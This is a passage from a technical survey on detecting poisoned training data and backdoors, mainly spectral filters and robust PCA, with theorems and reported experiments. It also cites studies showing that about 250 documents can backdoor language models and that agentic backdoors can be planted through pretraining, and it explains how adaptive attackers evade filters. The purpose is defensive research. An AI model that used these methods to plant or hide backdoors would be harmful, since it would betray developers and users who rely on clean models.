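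The last three columns give the number of planted images that SPECTRE removes without whitening, with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and in its full form. Comparing these numbers for the single-pixel attack shows what each part of the method contributes.

| Planted images | Attack success, no defence | After plain PCA filter | After SPECTRE | Removed, no whitening | Removed, ordinary covariance | Removed, robust covariance |
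|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% | 0 | 51 | 124 |

With 250 planted images, the plain filter did much worse here than in Tran and colleagues' tests, which used the same data set and a similar network but different marks and labels. Its success evidently depends on details of the attack that a defender cannot observe. Whitening by the ordinary covariance recovers some planted images because they can still lie unusually far from the centre, as in the earlier example.

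SPECTRE also worked against attacks that vary the mark from one planted image to the next, which weakens the direction the planted images share. After its filtering, the attack success rate was at most 0.4% in every test with altered pixels or periodic patterns. In nine tests where the planted images looked correctly labelled, SPECTRE removed all of them, while the plain filter removed all of them in two tests and at most 47 in the others.

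Hayase and colleagues tried replacing ordinary PCA with robust PCA for the projection, citing the 2020 algorithms of Kong, Jambulapati and their colleagues, but saw no improvement. This is probably because the projection must preserve the direction of the planted points, and an algorithm that recovers the clean subspace may discard it.

The number of components also matters for the plain filter. Le and colleagues tested it on models of program code and found that the usual settings were often not the best. Using ten or more components helped when 1% of the data were poisoned. Every attack they tried could reach 100% success at that poisoning rate.

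### A theorem for the whitened filter

SPECTRE was published without a proof that it removes planted examples. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) gives one for a simplified setting. In federated learning, a server trains a model with many clients, who don't share their data. In the simplified setting, the server sees only each client's average representation for a label, and some clients may be malicious.

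The theorem assumes that the clean representations are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the planted ones from another Gaussian with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. After whitening with Σ_c, the planted points must have variance at most ξ < 1 in every direction, so they must be more tightly clustered than the clean points. The separation ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)(μ_p − μ_c)‖ is the distance between the two means after whitening.

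For any exponent m, if

ρ ≥ C_m √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

and there are at least of order d²/ε³ points, up to logarithms, then filtering reduces the planted share from ε to at most C′_m ε^m, with probability 9/10. The constants C_m and C′_m depend only on m, and ε must be small.

The theorem is a large improvement over the lemma of Tran and colleagues. At ε = 1%, √log(1/ε) is about 2.1, while the lemma requires a distance of 24.5σ. The units also differ, because the theorem measures distance relative to the clean variance in the planted direction, so high variance in other directions no longer matters.

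The proof first shows that, because the robust covariance is accurate, the clean data contribute about the same variance in every direction after whitening. The planted points add roughly ερ² of variance in their own direction, so the top component lines up with that direction. The squared sine of the angle between the two is at most of order (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/ρ⁴. Thresholding the coordinate along this component then removes nearly all the planted points. The analysis covers scoring by the top component alone, not the weighted score with α = 4.

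Wang and colleagues also show by example that the robust covariance is necessary. In their example, all the planted points lie at a single place along a direction in which the clean data vary little. A filter without whitening removes only clean points, so the planted points' share of the data rises. If the data are whitened with the ordinary covariance instead, PCA has only a small chance of picking the right direction in high dimensions.

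This setting is much easier for the defender than strong contamination because it is a form of Huber's model and also requires the planted points to be Gaussian. The experiments also fell far short of the required sample size. The SPECTRE baseline worked in d = 32 dimensions with a fraction ε = 0.15 of the clients malicious, so d²/ε³ is about 300,000, but only 50 clients reported to the server per round. The next section discusses how far a defender can justify such assumptions for real representations.

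The experiments also showed that if a filter misses a few malicious clients in each round, the backdoor can build up over many rounds. With 15% malicious clients and SPECTRE applied to representations, the attack success rate after prolonged training was 99% on handwritten characters and 76% on CIFAR-10. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues train a second model on the filtered data and stop early, before it learns the backdoor. A main model trained on all the data makes the first prediction. If that prediction is the label under attack, the second model's prediction replaces it. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% and 1.4%, respectively.

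### How the filters fare now

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, with experiments at least a year older) reports the clearest failure of the plain filter. The dataset contains 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken commands in twelve classes. The attacker adds a quiet sound to a tenth of the largest class and relabels these recordings as the word "left". The spectral filter removed 70.3% of the poisoned recordings and 43.3% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 70.8%.

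These results are weaker evidence of the filter's usual performance than they seem, because about 60% of the examples labeled "left" were poisoned (5,407 poisoned recordings and 3,577 clean ones). Spectral filtering assumes that poisoned points are a minority within their label, and changing the threshold can't fix a violation of that assumption. The study does show that removing most of the poison may achieve nothing, since the filter left about 1,600 poisoned recordings in place, and that a different signal can work where PCA fails. Thebaud and colleagues learned representations without using the labels, grouped similar recordings, and discarded those whose label disagreed with the majority of their group. With one refinement, this removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and attack success fell to 0.25%.

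Newer filters are meant to work without the corrupted fraction as an input. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of image-text pairs with a method not based on PCA. It uses public pretrained models to compute six features of each pair, such as whether images that look alike have similar texts, and whether a phrase recurs unusually often. It then derives five rankings of the pairs from these features and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top tenth. It chooses how much to remove by looking for a point where these counts drop, and then refines the selection using phrases or feature values that the suspected pairs share.

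Over 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 configurations, attack success was at most 1% after training on the filtered data. The advantage of an adaptive cutoff is clearest at high poison rates. When one attack poisoned 20% of the data, its success rate was 4% with TraceGuard and 97.6% with a version that always removed 5%.

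But not knowing the corrupted fraction leads to errors. On data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed one. For the attack just mentioned, it missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. In another case, it removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Removing all of them would have reduced this to under 2%. An attacker who knew the method could also evade it. In one test, varying the wording lowered the share of poison removed to 12.7%, and the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

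Comparing such results across papers is difficult because researchers test their defences in different ways. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences. They found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Strong contamination describes an adaptive attacker, so for many of these defences neither a theorem nor an experiment covers that case.

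Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. Spectral Signatures did poorly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels with 500 training images each. Averaged over attacks and networks, the attack success rate after filtering was 41% when 0.5% of the data were poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%.

The poisoning rates here are also fractions of the whole data set. If all the marked images receive the same label, a rate of 1% means 500 of them, as many as there are clean images with that label. At 5%, they outnumber the clean ones five to one. They are a minority only at the lowest rate, where they still make up a third of the images with that label, far more than in the original tests. An attacker with that much access is a real threat, but a defender could detect the attack by counting the examples per label.

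Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the performance of several of them. If a filter takes the corrupted fraction as an input, its default value is only a guess at how much of the data the attacker corrupted. When they repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence for or against a defence.

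## Whether a defender can know the clean statistics

The theorems behind spectral filtering assume things about the clean data that someone with a poisoned training set may have no way to justify. The argument that no defender can justify them has five premises:

1. The defender has no sample known to be clean.
2. The representations come from a network that learned from the poisoned data, so the statistics of the clean points move too.
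3. Clean data mix many groups, and the rare ones look like planted points.
4. The corrupted fraction is unknown and may be tiny.
5. An attacker who knows the assumed family of distributions can stay within it.

All five are partly true, but even when a premise prevents a defender from finding the planted points, the defender may still be able to estimate the principal components.

### What a vetted sample can tell

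Defenders can check some examples by hand, and many published defences assume they have. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that assume 100 verified clean examples, others that assume 1,000, and one that by default assumes a fifth of the training set, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

How many vetted clean points a defender needs depends on what the defender wants to learn. Estimating a covariance to within a relative error δ in every direction requires about d/δ² points in d dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The CIFAR-10 representations used to test SPECTRE have 4,096 coordinates, so an error of 10% requires about 410,000 points, roughly eight times the size of the training set. With only 1,000 vetted images, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 perpendicular directions, so whitening is impossible. If the defender first projects the data onto a few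 directions, the same 10% error requires about 1,000 points for 10 dimensions and 10,000 for 100.

PCA needs on the order of r/δ² points to reach an error of δλ₁, where r is the effective rank and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. With r = 20 and δ = 10%, that is on the order of 2,000 points, regardless of the dimension.

Checking a direction that an algorithm has already returned is easier still. For Gaussian data, a variance estimated from n points has a relative standard error of √(2/n), so a defender can use 200 vetted points to estimate the variance along that direction to within about 10%. This does not show whether another direction has more variance.

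All of this assumes that the vetted points are clean. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences after mixing poisoned examples into their trusted sets. One poisoned image among 100 cut the share of poison that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. Eight poisoned images among 1,000 raised the attack success rate after a backdoor-removal method from 13% to 82%.

Human inspection may not prevent this. People are good at spotting wrong labels, but Zeng and colleagues found them close to chance at spotting poisoned images when the attacker had altered the image and left the label correct. Han and colleagues found that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. At that miss rate, if 1% of the candidate images are poisoned this way, nearly 9 of every 1,000 that pass inspection are poisoned.

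This much impurity harms a variance estimate less than it harms those five defences, because the defender can run a robust estimator on the vetted set with a slightly smaller ε. But the vetted set is then another corrupted sample, and the estimator needs the usual assumptions about it.

Zeng and colleagues also describe how to find clean examples automatically. A network trained on clean data tends to make large errors on poisoned data, so their method searches for the split of the training set where a network trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. The images it selected were all clean under a wide range of attacks. Choosing the images with the lowest spectral scores worked much less well. Against one attack that changed labels, 82.7% of the images chosen this way were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random choice.

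This is a serious objection to the first premise, but it assumes that the poison's distribution is visibly different from the clean data's. The selected images are also unlikely to be a random sample of the clean ones. A method that prefers images a network predicts easily will probably leave out unusual clean images, so the variance of its selection may be too low.

Han and colleagues use both verified clean images and images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. Their method compares each training image with both sets and flags those that resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks that use no trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. It does not need the clean covariance, but someone must already have found some of the poisoned images.

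### Representations from a poisoned network

A trained network's weights depend on all its training images and determine the representation of every image. An attacker who changes 1% of the images therefore changes all the representations, at least slightly. If "clean data" means the representations that a network trained on clean images would have produced, the corrupted fraction is 100%, and no theorem applies.

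Defining the clean data as the representations that the poisoned network assigns to the original images avoids this, because at most εn of them then differ from what the defender sees. The theorems then require the clean points to have light tails, or to be stable, under a network that the attacker helped to shape. The points also may not be independent draws, because the network has already fitted the same images.

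*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how far an attacker can shape what a model learns. In its model, the clean data form two Gaussian classes. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and relabels these points as the other class. The classifier is a linear function plus the square of one learned feature, u·x. The direction u that overlaps most with the trigger is the whitened trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the whole classifier by gradient descent, the learned direction had 60% to 95% of this maximum overlap.

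The learned feature lets an attacker use a weaker trigger. Against a purely linear classifier, the trigger strength α must grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned points needs a trigger ten times as strong. With the learned feature, α grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction in poisoned points requires a trigger about three times as strong. The closed-form result assumes that the feature has already reached the best direction for the attacker, but attacks on neural networks trained on three image data sets also required weaker triggers when the networks could learn features.

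The network now has a feature that tracks the trigger, and a defender could not predict from any earlier data set how the clean points vary along it. But if the feature responds strongly to the trigger, it also separates the planted points from the clean ones, which helps a spectral filter.

The obvious remedy is to train the encoder, the network that computes representations, on other data. Han and colleagues train theirs on CIFAR-100 and use it to clean CIFAR-10 and another image set. The encoder is then fixed before the attacker acts, so each changed image changes only one representation, and the strong contamination model fits exactly. But nothing in its training makes such an encoder respond to the trigger. Han and colleagues note that detecting poisoned images that differ from clean ones by small perturbations requires a detailed representation, and therefore many dimensions, which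 again raises the number of vetted points needed.

Whether a defender can trust the encoder also depends on its training data. CIFAR-100 is small and curated, but large general-purpose encoders are trained on data from the web. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs, by buying expired domains.

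*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 0.13% of attempts that would succeed.

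Poisoning an encoder's training data harms this defence only if it affects how the encoder treats the defender's own data, so the attacker would have to anticipate which encoder the defender will use. An independent encoder therefore answers the second premise against most attackers, if the defender has some reason to trust the encoder's training data.

### Rare groups in clean data

Suppose that, along some direction, 99.5% of the clean points follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The rest form two groups of 0.25% each, centred at 20 and −20 with the same spread. The total variance along this direction is 3, and the two groups account for two thirds of it. An adversary who starts with purely Gaussian data and plants the same two groups produces a data set that looks exactly the same.

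No algorithm can tell these cases apart, which limits what any algorithm can guarantee. Suppose a second, uncorrelated direction has variance 2 in both cases. The first direction has variance 3 if the small groups are clean and 1 if they are planted, so the second direction is the better choice only if they are planted. The safest choice is a direction between the two, which captures 80% of the maximum variance in either case, and no direction captures more than 80% in both.

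The theorems avoid this problem by excluding one of the cases. A sub-Gaussian assumption with a moderate constant rules out the small groups as clean data. A bound on fourth moments admits them only with a large constant, because the average fourth power of the coordinate is about 91 times the square of its variance, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian. With its other constants set to one, the 2024 deflation theorem of Jambulapati and colleagues then gives a loss of about 95% at ε = 1%, compared with 17% for Gaussian data. At ε = 0.01% the loss falls to about 10%. Measuring the variance along this direction to within 10% also takes a larger vetted sample, about 9,000 points instead of 200.

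Mixed data can still be stable. If half of the clean points were centred at 20 and half at −20, the most extreme 1% would contribute only about 1.3% of the variance, and deleting them would hardly matter. Stability fails when a group is both rare and far from the rest. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' experiment, in which the filter still worked after they merged cats and dogs, two groups of equal size, under one label.

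Labels help when they match the groups, because a defender can then filter each label separately. But a label such as "bird" covers many unlabelled kinds of image. A vetted sample helps here only if it contains the rare kinds. A random sample of 100 vetted points would miss both small groups in the example about 61% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would miss both less than 1% of the time. Han and colleagues found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. They also point out that a defence built only on verified clean data has to treat every departure from that data as suspicious.

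The third premise therefore holds for both tail-bound and stability assumptions. A defender can support such an assumption only by knowing how the data arose or by having a vetted sample much larger than 1/p, where p is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest group that matters.

### A corrupted fraction close to zero

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known evidence that the corrupted fraction can be tiny. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

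The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present gave a similar result. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

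Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison, and later work suggests that it can. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent carry out a harmful action, and tested it after several more stages of clean training. Using 250 poisoned documents had no effect in any of five configurations. With 2,500, the agent misbehaved on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. These were single training runs, and the later clean training may account for part of the difference. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one kind of backdoor.

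The theory of Seddik and Seddik explains only part of the pattern. The poisoned share of the text fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest. Their exponent implies that the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, compared with 4.7 times for a linear model. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same attack throughout. The poisoned share may still be what matters for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) discusses scaling laws that depend directly on the fraction of poisoned data.

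A tiny ε helps a defender who only wants the principal components. If 0.00016% of the points are planted, they must lie about 790 standard deviations from the mean to add as much variance as one clean coordinate has. The defender also doesn't need to know ε precisely. At the average length of the poisoned documents, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. With 4,096 coordinates per document, sampling error alone would be about 0.5%, ignoring constants. A defender who assumes ε = 0.07%, which is hundreds of times too high, gets an error bound of the same size for sub-Gaussian data.

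With a bound of 0.07%, the removal rule of Tran and colleagues would discard about 160,000 documents to catch 250 planted ones. Their lemma would require the planted and clean means to be more than 1,900 standard deviations apart. So the fourth premise prevents detection by variance in large training sets, but it does little harm to estimation.

The defender still needs some upper bound on the fraction of corrupted points. In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues reject the distributional assumptions of earlier work as impractical and give the defender no clean data, but their method requires the dimension of the clean subspace and a lower bound on the number of clean points.

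### True centres against estimated centres

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares a defender who knows a clean statistic with one who must estimate it. Each defender removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier for two classes. A point is kept only if it lies within a certain distance of the centre of its class, and is also close enough to that centre when measured along the line joining the two centres. The first defender, called an oracle in the paper, uses the true centres, while the second estimates them by averaging the poisoned data in each class.

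The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds points without removing any. If the number of added points is 30% of the number of clean points, 23% of the resulting data set is poisoned.

| Data set | Poison added | Test error without poison | Worst test error found, true centres | Worst test error found, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 (13,007 images, 784 coordinates) | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
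| Dogs and fish (1,800 images, 2,048 coordinates) | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews (25,000 texts, 89,527 coordinates) | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

For the true centres, Steinhardt and colleagues also computed upper bounds of 7% for the digits and 10% for dogs and fish, which cover every attack of this kind. The bounds assume that training and test losses are close and that the defence removes no clean points that matter much.

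The gap between the defenders arises because the attack moves the estimated centres. Nearly all the planted points are in one place, so they pull the average of their class towards them. This rotates the line between the two centres and the region that the defender accepts, which now includes points far outside the original region.

The comparison is strong evidence that knowing the centres can matter a great deal, but it does not show that a defender has to know them. With up to 5% of added poison, the computed bounds remained low for both image sets even with estimated centres. The estimates were ordinary averages, which an attacker can move much more easily than a robust estimate of the mean. The result therefore measures the harm from estimating the centres with ordinary averages when the corrupted fraction is high.

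Knowing the true centres is not always enough to protect a defender. The film reviews have so many irrelevant coordinates that an attacker can do a lot of damage without leaving the accepted region. A follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), showed that attacks designed with the defence in mind can evade many common anomaly detectors, including one based on singular value decomposition.

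This supports the fifth premise, but its consequences for PCA are milder than they seem. Suppose the clean coordinates along some direction are Gaussian with variance 1. An adversary who replaces 1% of them can make the data look like a sample from a Gaussian with variance 1.04. A defender can't detect the tampering, because the corrupted data still fit the assumed family. But the variance has changed by only 4%, which is within the error that the sub-Gaussian theorem allows at ε = 1% when its constant is set to one.

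The theorems already cover an adversary who imitates the family, so the fifth premise does not undermine their bounds on captured variance. It does rule out any guarantee of finding all the planted points, and the points that remain may still be enough for a backdoor.

### Keeping track of where data come from

A defender can know the clean statistics without inferring them from a corrupted data set by recording where each training example came from, in a form nobody can later alter. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, recommends that AI companies do this for all their training data. This would stop an insider from adding unrecorded data, and would let a company filter its data before training and use that data in later audits. The note's author suspects that frontier companies currently audit only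 their finished models.

Such records would help the defender check several premises. If 97% of the examples come from sources that the defender controls, at most 3% are corrupted, which gives the defender a sound value for ε. The 97% also serve as a vetted sample, possibly large enough to estimate a covariance in hundreds of dimensions. Similar records for an encoder would show whether an attacker could have influenced it.

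However, a web page with a perfect record of its origin can still contain poison that someone wrote into it, so the bound on ε is only as reliable as the judgement about which sources to trust. For a language model trained mostly on the open web, the untrusted share may be close to 100%. Hu and colleagues recommend trusted sources and screening, but they consider checking what an agent does more practical, since nobody can guarantee clean data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive data-level defences. Its tests included defences tuned on a clean version of the poisoned data set.

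The covariance of the trusted part may also differ from that of the clean data, for example if the other 3% contain a rare group that the defender's own sources lack.

### Which assumptions a defender can justify

| What a method needs | Can a defender justify it? |
|---|---|
| Exact clean covariance | No, because any finite sample leaves an error |
| A covariance accurate in every direction, for whitening | In a few dimensions, with a vetted sample |
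| The centre | Seldom, but pairing the points makes it unnecessary |
| A tail bound, or stability of the clean points | Only from knowledge of how the data arose |
| An upper bound on ε | Yes, if records show how much came from untrusted sources |

The argument fully succeeds only against methods that need exact moments, and few do. Its strongest premise against robust PCA is the one about rare groups, because tail bounds and stability both require that there be none. A vetted sample reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 random clean points contain no member of some group, the defender can be 95% confident that the group makes up less than 0.3% of the clean data. But a group of 0.2% at a distance of 30 standard deviations would still contribute more variance than all the other points together.

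## What can be guaranteed about variance with no assumptions

An assumption-free guarantee is a bound that holds for every clean data set and every corruption of at most εn points, stated using only quantities the defender can compute or enforce. A defender who can't rule out a rare, distant group of clean points needs this kind of guarantee. If points may lie arbitrarily far from the origin, no algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the top variance than a random guess does. Ordinary PCA has a guarantee with explicit constants if the defender limits how far points can lie from the origin.

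### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose the defender receives n points. Of these, εn lie on the first axis, half at R and half at −R. Another εn lie on the second axis in the same way, and the rest are at zero. The adversary may have replaced εn points at zero with the group on the second axis. The clean variance is then εR² along the first axis and zero in every perpendicular direction. If the adversary instead planted the group on the first axis, all the clean variance lies along the second axis. Strong contamination allows both cases, and the defender receives the same data in each.

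Let v be the direction that an algorithm returns, with coordinates v₁ and v₂ along the two axes. It captures a variance of v₁²εR² on one of the two clean data sets and v₂²εR² on the other. Since v₁² + v₂² is at most 1, at least one of these variances is at most εR²/2, so the algorithm loses at least εR²/2, half of the top variance, on that data set. A randomised algorithm does no better on average, because the same argument applies to the expected values of v₁² and v₂². At ε = 1% and R = 1,000, the loss is at least 5,000, and it grows without limit as R grows.

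The problem is harder when the adversary can delete clean points. Suppose the defender receives only points at zero. The clean data may have had εn points at R and −R on any one of the d axes, which the adversary then moved to zero. The squared coordinates of the defender's direction v add up to 1, so for at least one of these clean data sets v captures at most a share 1/d of the top variance. A direction drawn uniformly at random captures on average 1/d of the total variance, which is at least λ₁/d. No algorithm can guarantee an expected share of the top variance larger than 1/d.

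*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (Kothari and Steurer, 2017) uses a similar example to explain why robust estimation needs assumptions. Each clean point is zero with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a very wide Gaussian, so an adversary who replaces the nonzero points erases all information about the variance. Bounds on higher moments exclude such distributions, which is why the theorems for known families can guarantee better rates.

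Even the √ε error bound for an unknown mean requires an assumption, because it scales with the clean data's largest standard deviation, which the defender cannot determine from the corrupted data. Gao and colleagues need no assumptions only because they have a different goal, which is to find a subspace near most of the points.

### Points of limited length

Now suppose every point, clean or planted, has length at most R. When the adversary replaces a point x with y, the sum of the squared coordinates along a direction v changes by (v·y)² − (v·x)². Both squares lie between 0 and R², so after εn of the n points are replaced, the clean and observed second moments differ by at most εR² in every direction.

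Let u be the first component of the observed data and ℓ its eigenvalue. The clean variance along u is at least ℓ − εR². The observed variance along the true first component is at least λ₁ − εR², and ℓ is at least that large. So ordinary PCA captures clean variance of at least λ₁ − 2εR².

The same proof works for k components if we replace a point's squared coordinate with the squared length of its projection onto the k-dimensional subspace. That squared length also lies between 0 and R², so the subspace loses at most 2εR² in total, however large k is.

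The defender can compute ℓ − εR², a certificate that bounds from below the clean variance captured by the returned direction. The clean variance in any direction is at most ℓ + εR². Suppose all points have length one and ε is 1%. If ℓ is 0.3, the returned direction captures at least 0.29 and no direction captures more than 0.31, so the returned direction captures at least 93% of the best possible variance. If ℓ is 0.001, as it would be for unit vectors spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the certificate is −0.009, which is uninformative because variance is never negative.

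A subspace can have a useful certificate even when none of the directions that span it does. For example, if the 300 largest eigenvalues are all 0.001, no single direction has a useful certificate, but the subspace spanned by all 300 directions captures at least 0.29 of the clean variance, and no other 300-dimensional subspace captures more than 0.31.

A defender who does not know ε can still calculate how large it can be before the certificate fails. With unit vectors, the certificate is positive as long as ε is below ℓ, so an eigenvalue of 0.3 gives a positive certificate for any corrupted fraction below 30%.

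The theorem requires no minimum sample size, because it concerns a fixed list of points. Its weakness is that the bound depends on R². The average squared length of the points cannot exceed R², so the bound on the lost share is at least 2ε times the effective rank. At ε = 1%, the bound is at least 6% for an effective rank of 3 and at least 40% for an effective rank of 20. From 50 upwards it is at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. The sub-Gaussian theorem of Jambulapati and colleagues does not depend on R², but it assumes a tail bound.

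For ordinary PCA, the factor of 2 is the best possible. Suppose 5,099 of 10,000 clean unit vectors lie on the first axis and 4,901 on the second, balanced between the positive and negative sides. If the adversary moves 100 of them from the first axis to the second, the counts become 4,999 and 5,001, and PCA returns the second axis. The loss is 0.0198, just under the bound of 0.02. Other methods could improve on this bound by at most a factor of two. If the defender sees 5,000 points on each axis, either axis may have held 5,100 of the clean points, and every direction loses at least 0.01 in one of these two cases.

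The trimmed variance along u, with the εn largest squares set to zero, is a sharper certificate that does not need R. At least (1 − ε)n of the points the defender has are clean, so the clean variance along u cannot be lower than this trimmed variance. For coordinates that look Gaussian, discarding the largest 1% of squares removes about 8.5% of the variance, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 gives a certificate of about 0.0009.

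This establishes how much variance the returned direction has, but the comparison with the best direction still depends on R. In the case just mentioned, another direction may have a clean variance as high as 0.011, so the returned direction is only guaranteed to have about 8% of the best direction's variance.

These bounds apply to second moments around a fixed centre. If the defender instead subtracts the mean of the corrupted data, the adversary can change the variance in a direction by nearly 4εR². For example, if all the clean points are at −R, moving a share ε of them to R raises the variance from 0 to 4ε(1 − ε)R².

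### Clipping and its price

A defender can enforce the limit on length by clipping or normalising the data. Clipping, which statisticians call winsorising, shrinks every point longer than R to length R. Normalising rescales every nonzero point to length one. Both operations treat each point separately, so the adversary still controls at most εn of the transformed points. The defender may choose R after looking at the data, for example as the median length, because the inequalities hold for every R at once.

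However, the guarantee is now relative to the first component of the clipped clean data, which may differ from that of the original clean data. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2018) describes a case in which the two are the same. It shows that, for elliptical distributions centred at zero whose density falls with distance, rescaling each point by a factor that depends only on its length preserves the eigenvectors of the covariance and the order of its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors stay the same because reversing the sign of one principal coordinate changes neither the distribution nor any point's length, so the rescaled coordinates remain uncorrelated.

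For other distributions, clipping can change which direction PCA returns. Suppose 1% of the clean points lie at 20 or −20 on the first axis, and the rest at 1 or −1 on the second. The variances along the two axes are 4 and 0.99. Clipping at R = 1 changes them to 0.01 and 0.99, so PCA returns the second axis and captures less than a quarter of the original top variance, even with no adversary. Assuming an elliptical distribution would exclude this data set, but that is again an assumption about the clean data.

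The certificate ℓ − εR² computed from the clipped data is also a lower bound on the captured variance of the original clean data, because clipping never lengthens a point and so cannot increase the clean variance along any direction. Normalising doesn't guarantee this, because it lengthens points shorter than one.

The upper bound on the best clean variance no longer holds. Let T be the average of max(‖x‖² − R², 0) over the clean points x. Clipping lowers the variance in any direction by at most T, so the total loss is at most 2εR² + T. In the example, T is 3.99, nearly all of the top variance. The defender can't compute T, because the adversary may have removed the longest clean points.

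A smaller R reduces the adversary's influence but increases T. Clipping at about the median length may also leave outliers with too much influence. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated 100 Gaussian points in ten dimensions with 20% contamination at a single place, and found that clipping estimated the covariance poorly when the eigenvalues were unequal. Their best results came from leaving the inner half of the points unchanged and moving the most distant ones to the centre. The assumption-free bound also covers this method, with R equal to the greatest length a transformed point can have.

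### How far the direction can turn

A bound on the angle needs a gap between eigenvalues. Han, Kim and Jung (2025), in *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA*, prove one for clipped data with no assumption about the distribution. Let g be the difference between the k-th and (k + 1)-th eigenvalues of the clipped clean data, and let Θ be the largest angle between the k-dimensional subspaces that PCA finds in the clean and the corrupted data after clipping. Then

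sin Θ ≤ 2εR²/g,

and if g is greater than 4εR²,

sin Θ ≤ εR²/(g − 2εR²).

The proof combines the εR² bound on the change in second moments with the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a change in a matrix can turn its leading eigenvectors.

The defender does not know the clean gap, but the same theorem holds with the observed gap in place of g, because the clean data differ from the observed data in at most εn points. For unit vectors whose top two observed eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.1, with ε = 1%, the angle is at most 3.2 degrees. The observed gap also improves the guarantee on captured variance, since the direction then loses at most λ₁ sin²Θ, or about 0.001, compared with the 0.02 that the general bound allows.

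Han, Kim and Jung also study how many points an adversary must replace to turn the estimated subspace by 90 degrees. Without clipping, replacing one point can turn one direction of the subspace this far, and replacing k points can make a whole k-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the clean one, if k is at most half the dimension of the data. After clipping to length R, the adversary must replace at least a fraction g/(2R²) of the points, where g is the clean gap. For unit vectors with a clean gap of 0.2, this is 10%.

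The angle bound weakens in high dimensions, growing like εd if R² grows in proportion to d while the gap stays fixed. The paper's high-dimensional simulations used only two outliers among 2,000 to 32,000 points, so εd was never above 1, and they provide little evidence about larger attacks.

*Adversarial Principal Component Analysis* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus) derives the exact worst case for a single outlier of known length when the clean points lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace. Let E be the smallest sum of the clean points' squared coordinates along any direction in the subspace, and let q be the outlier's squared length. If q is greater than E, an outlier perpendicular to the subspace completely replaces the weakest direction in the PCA estimate, so the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces is 90 degrees.

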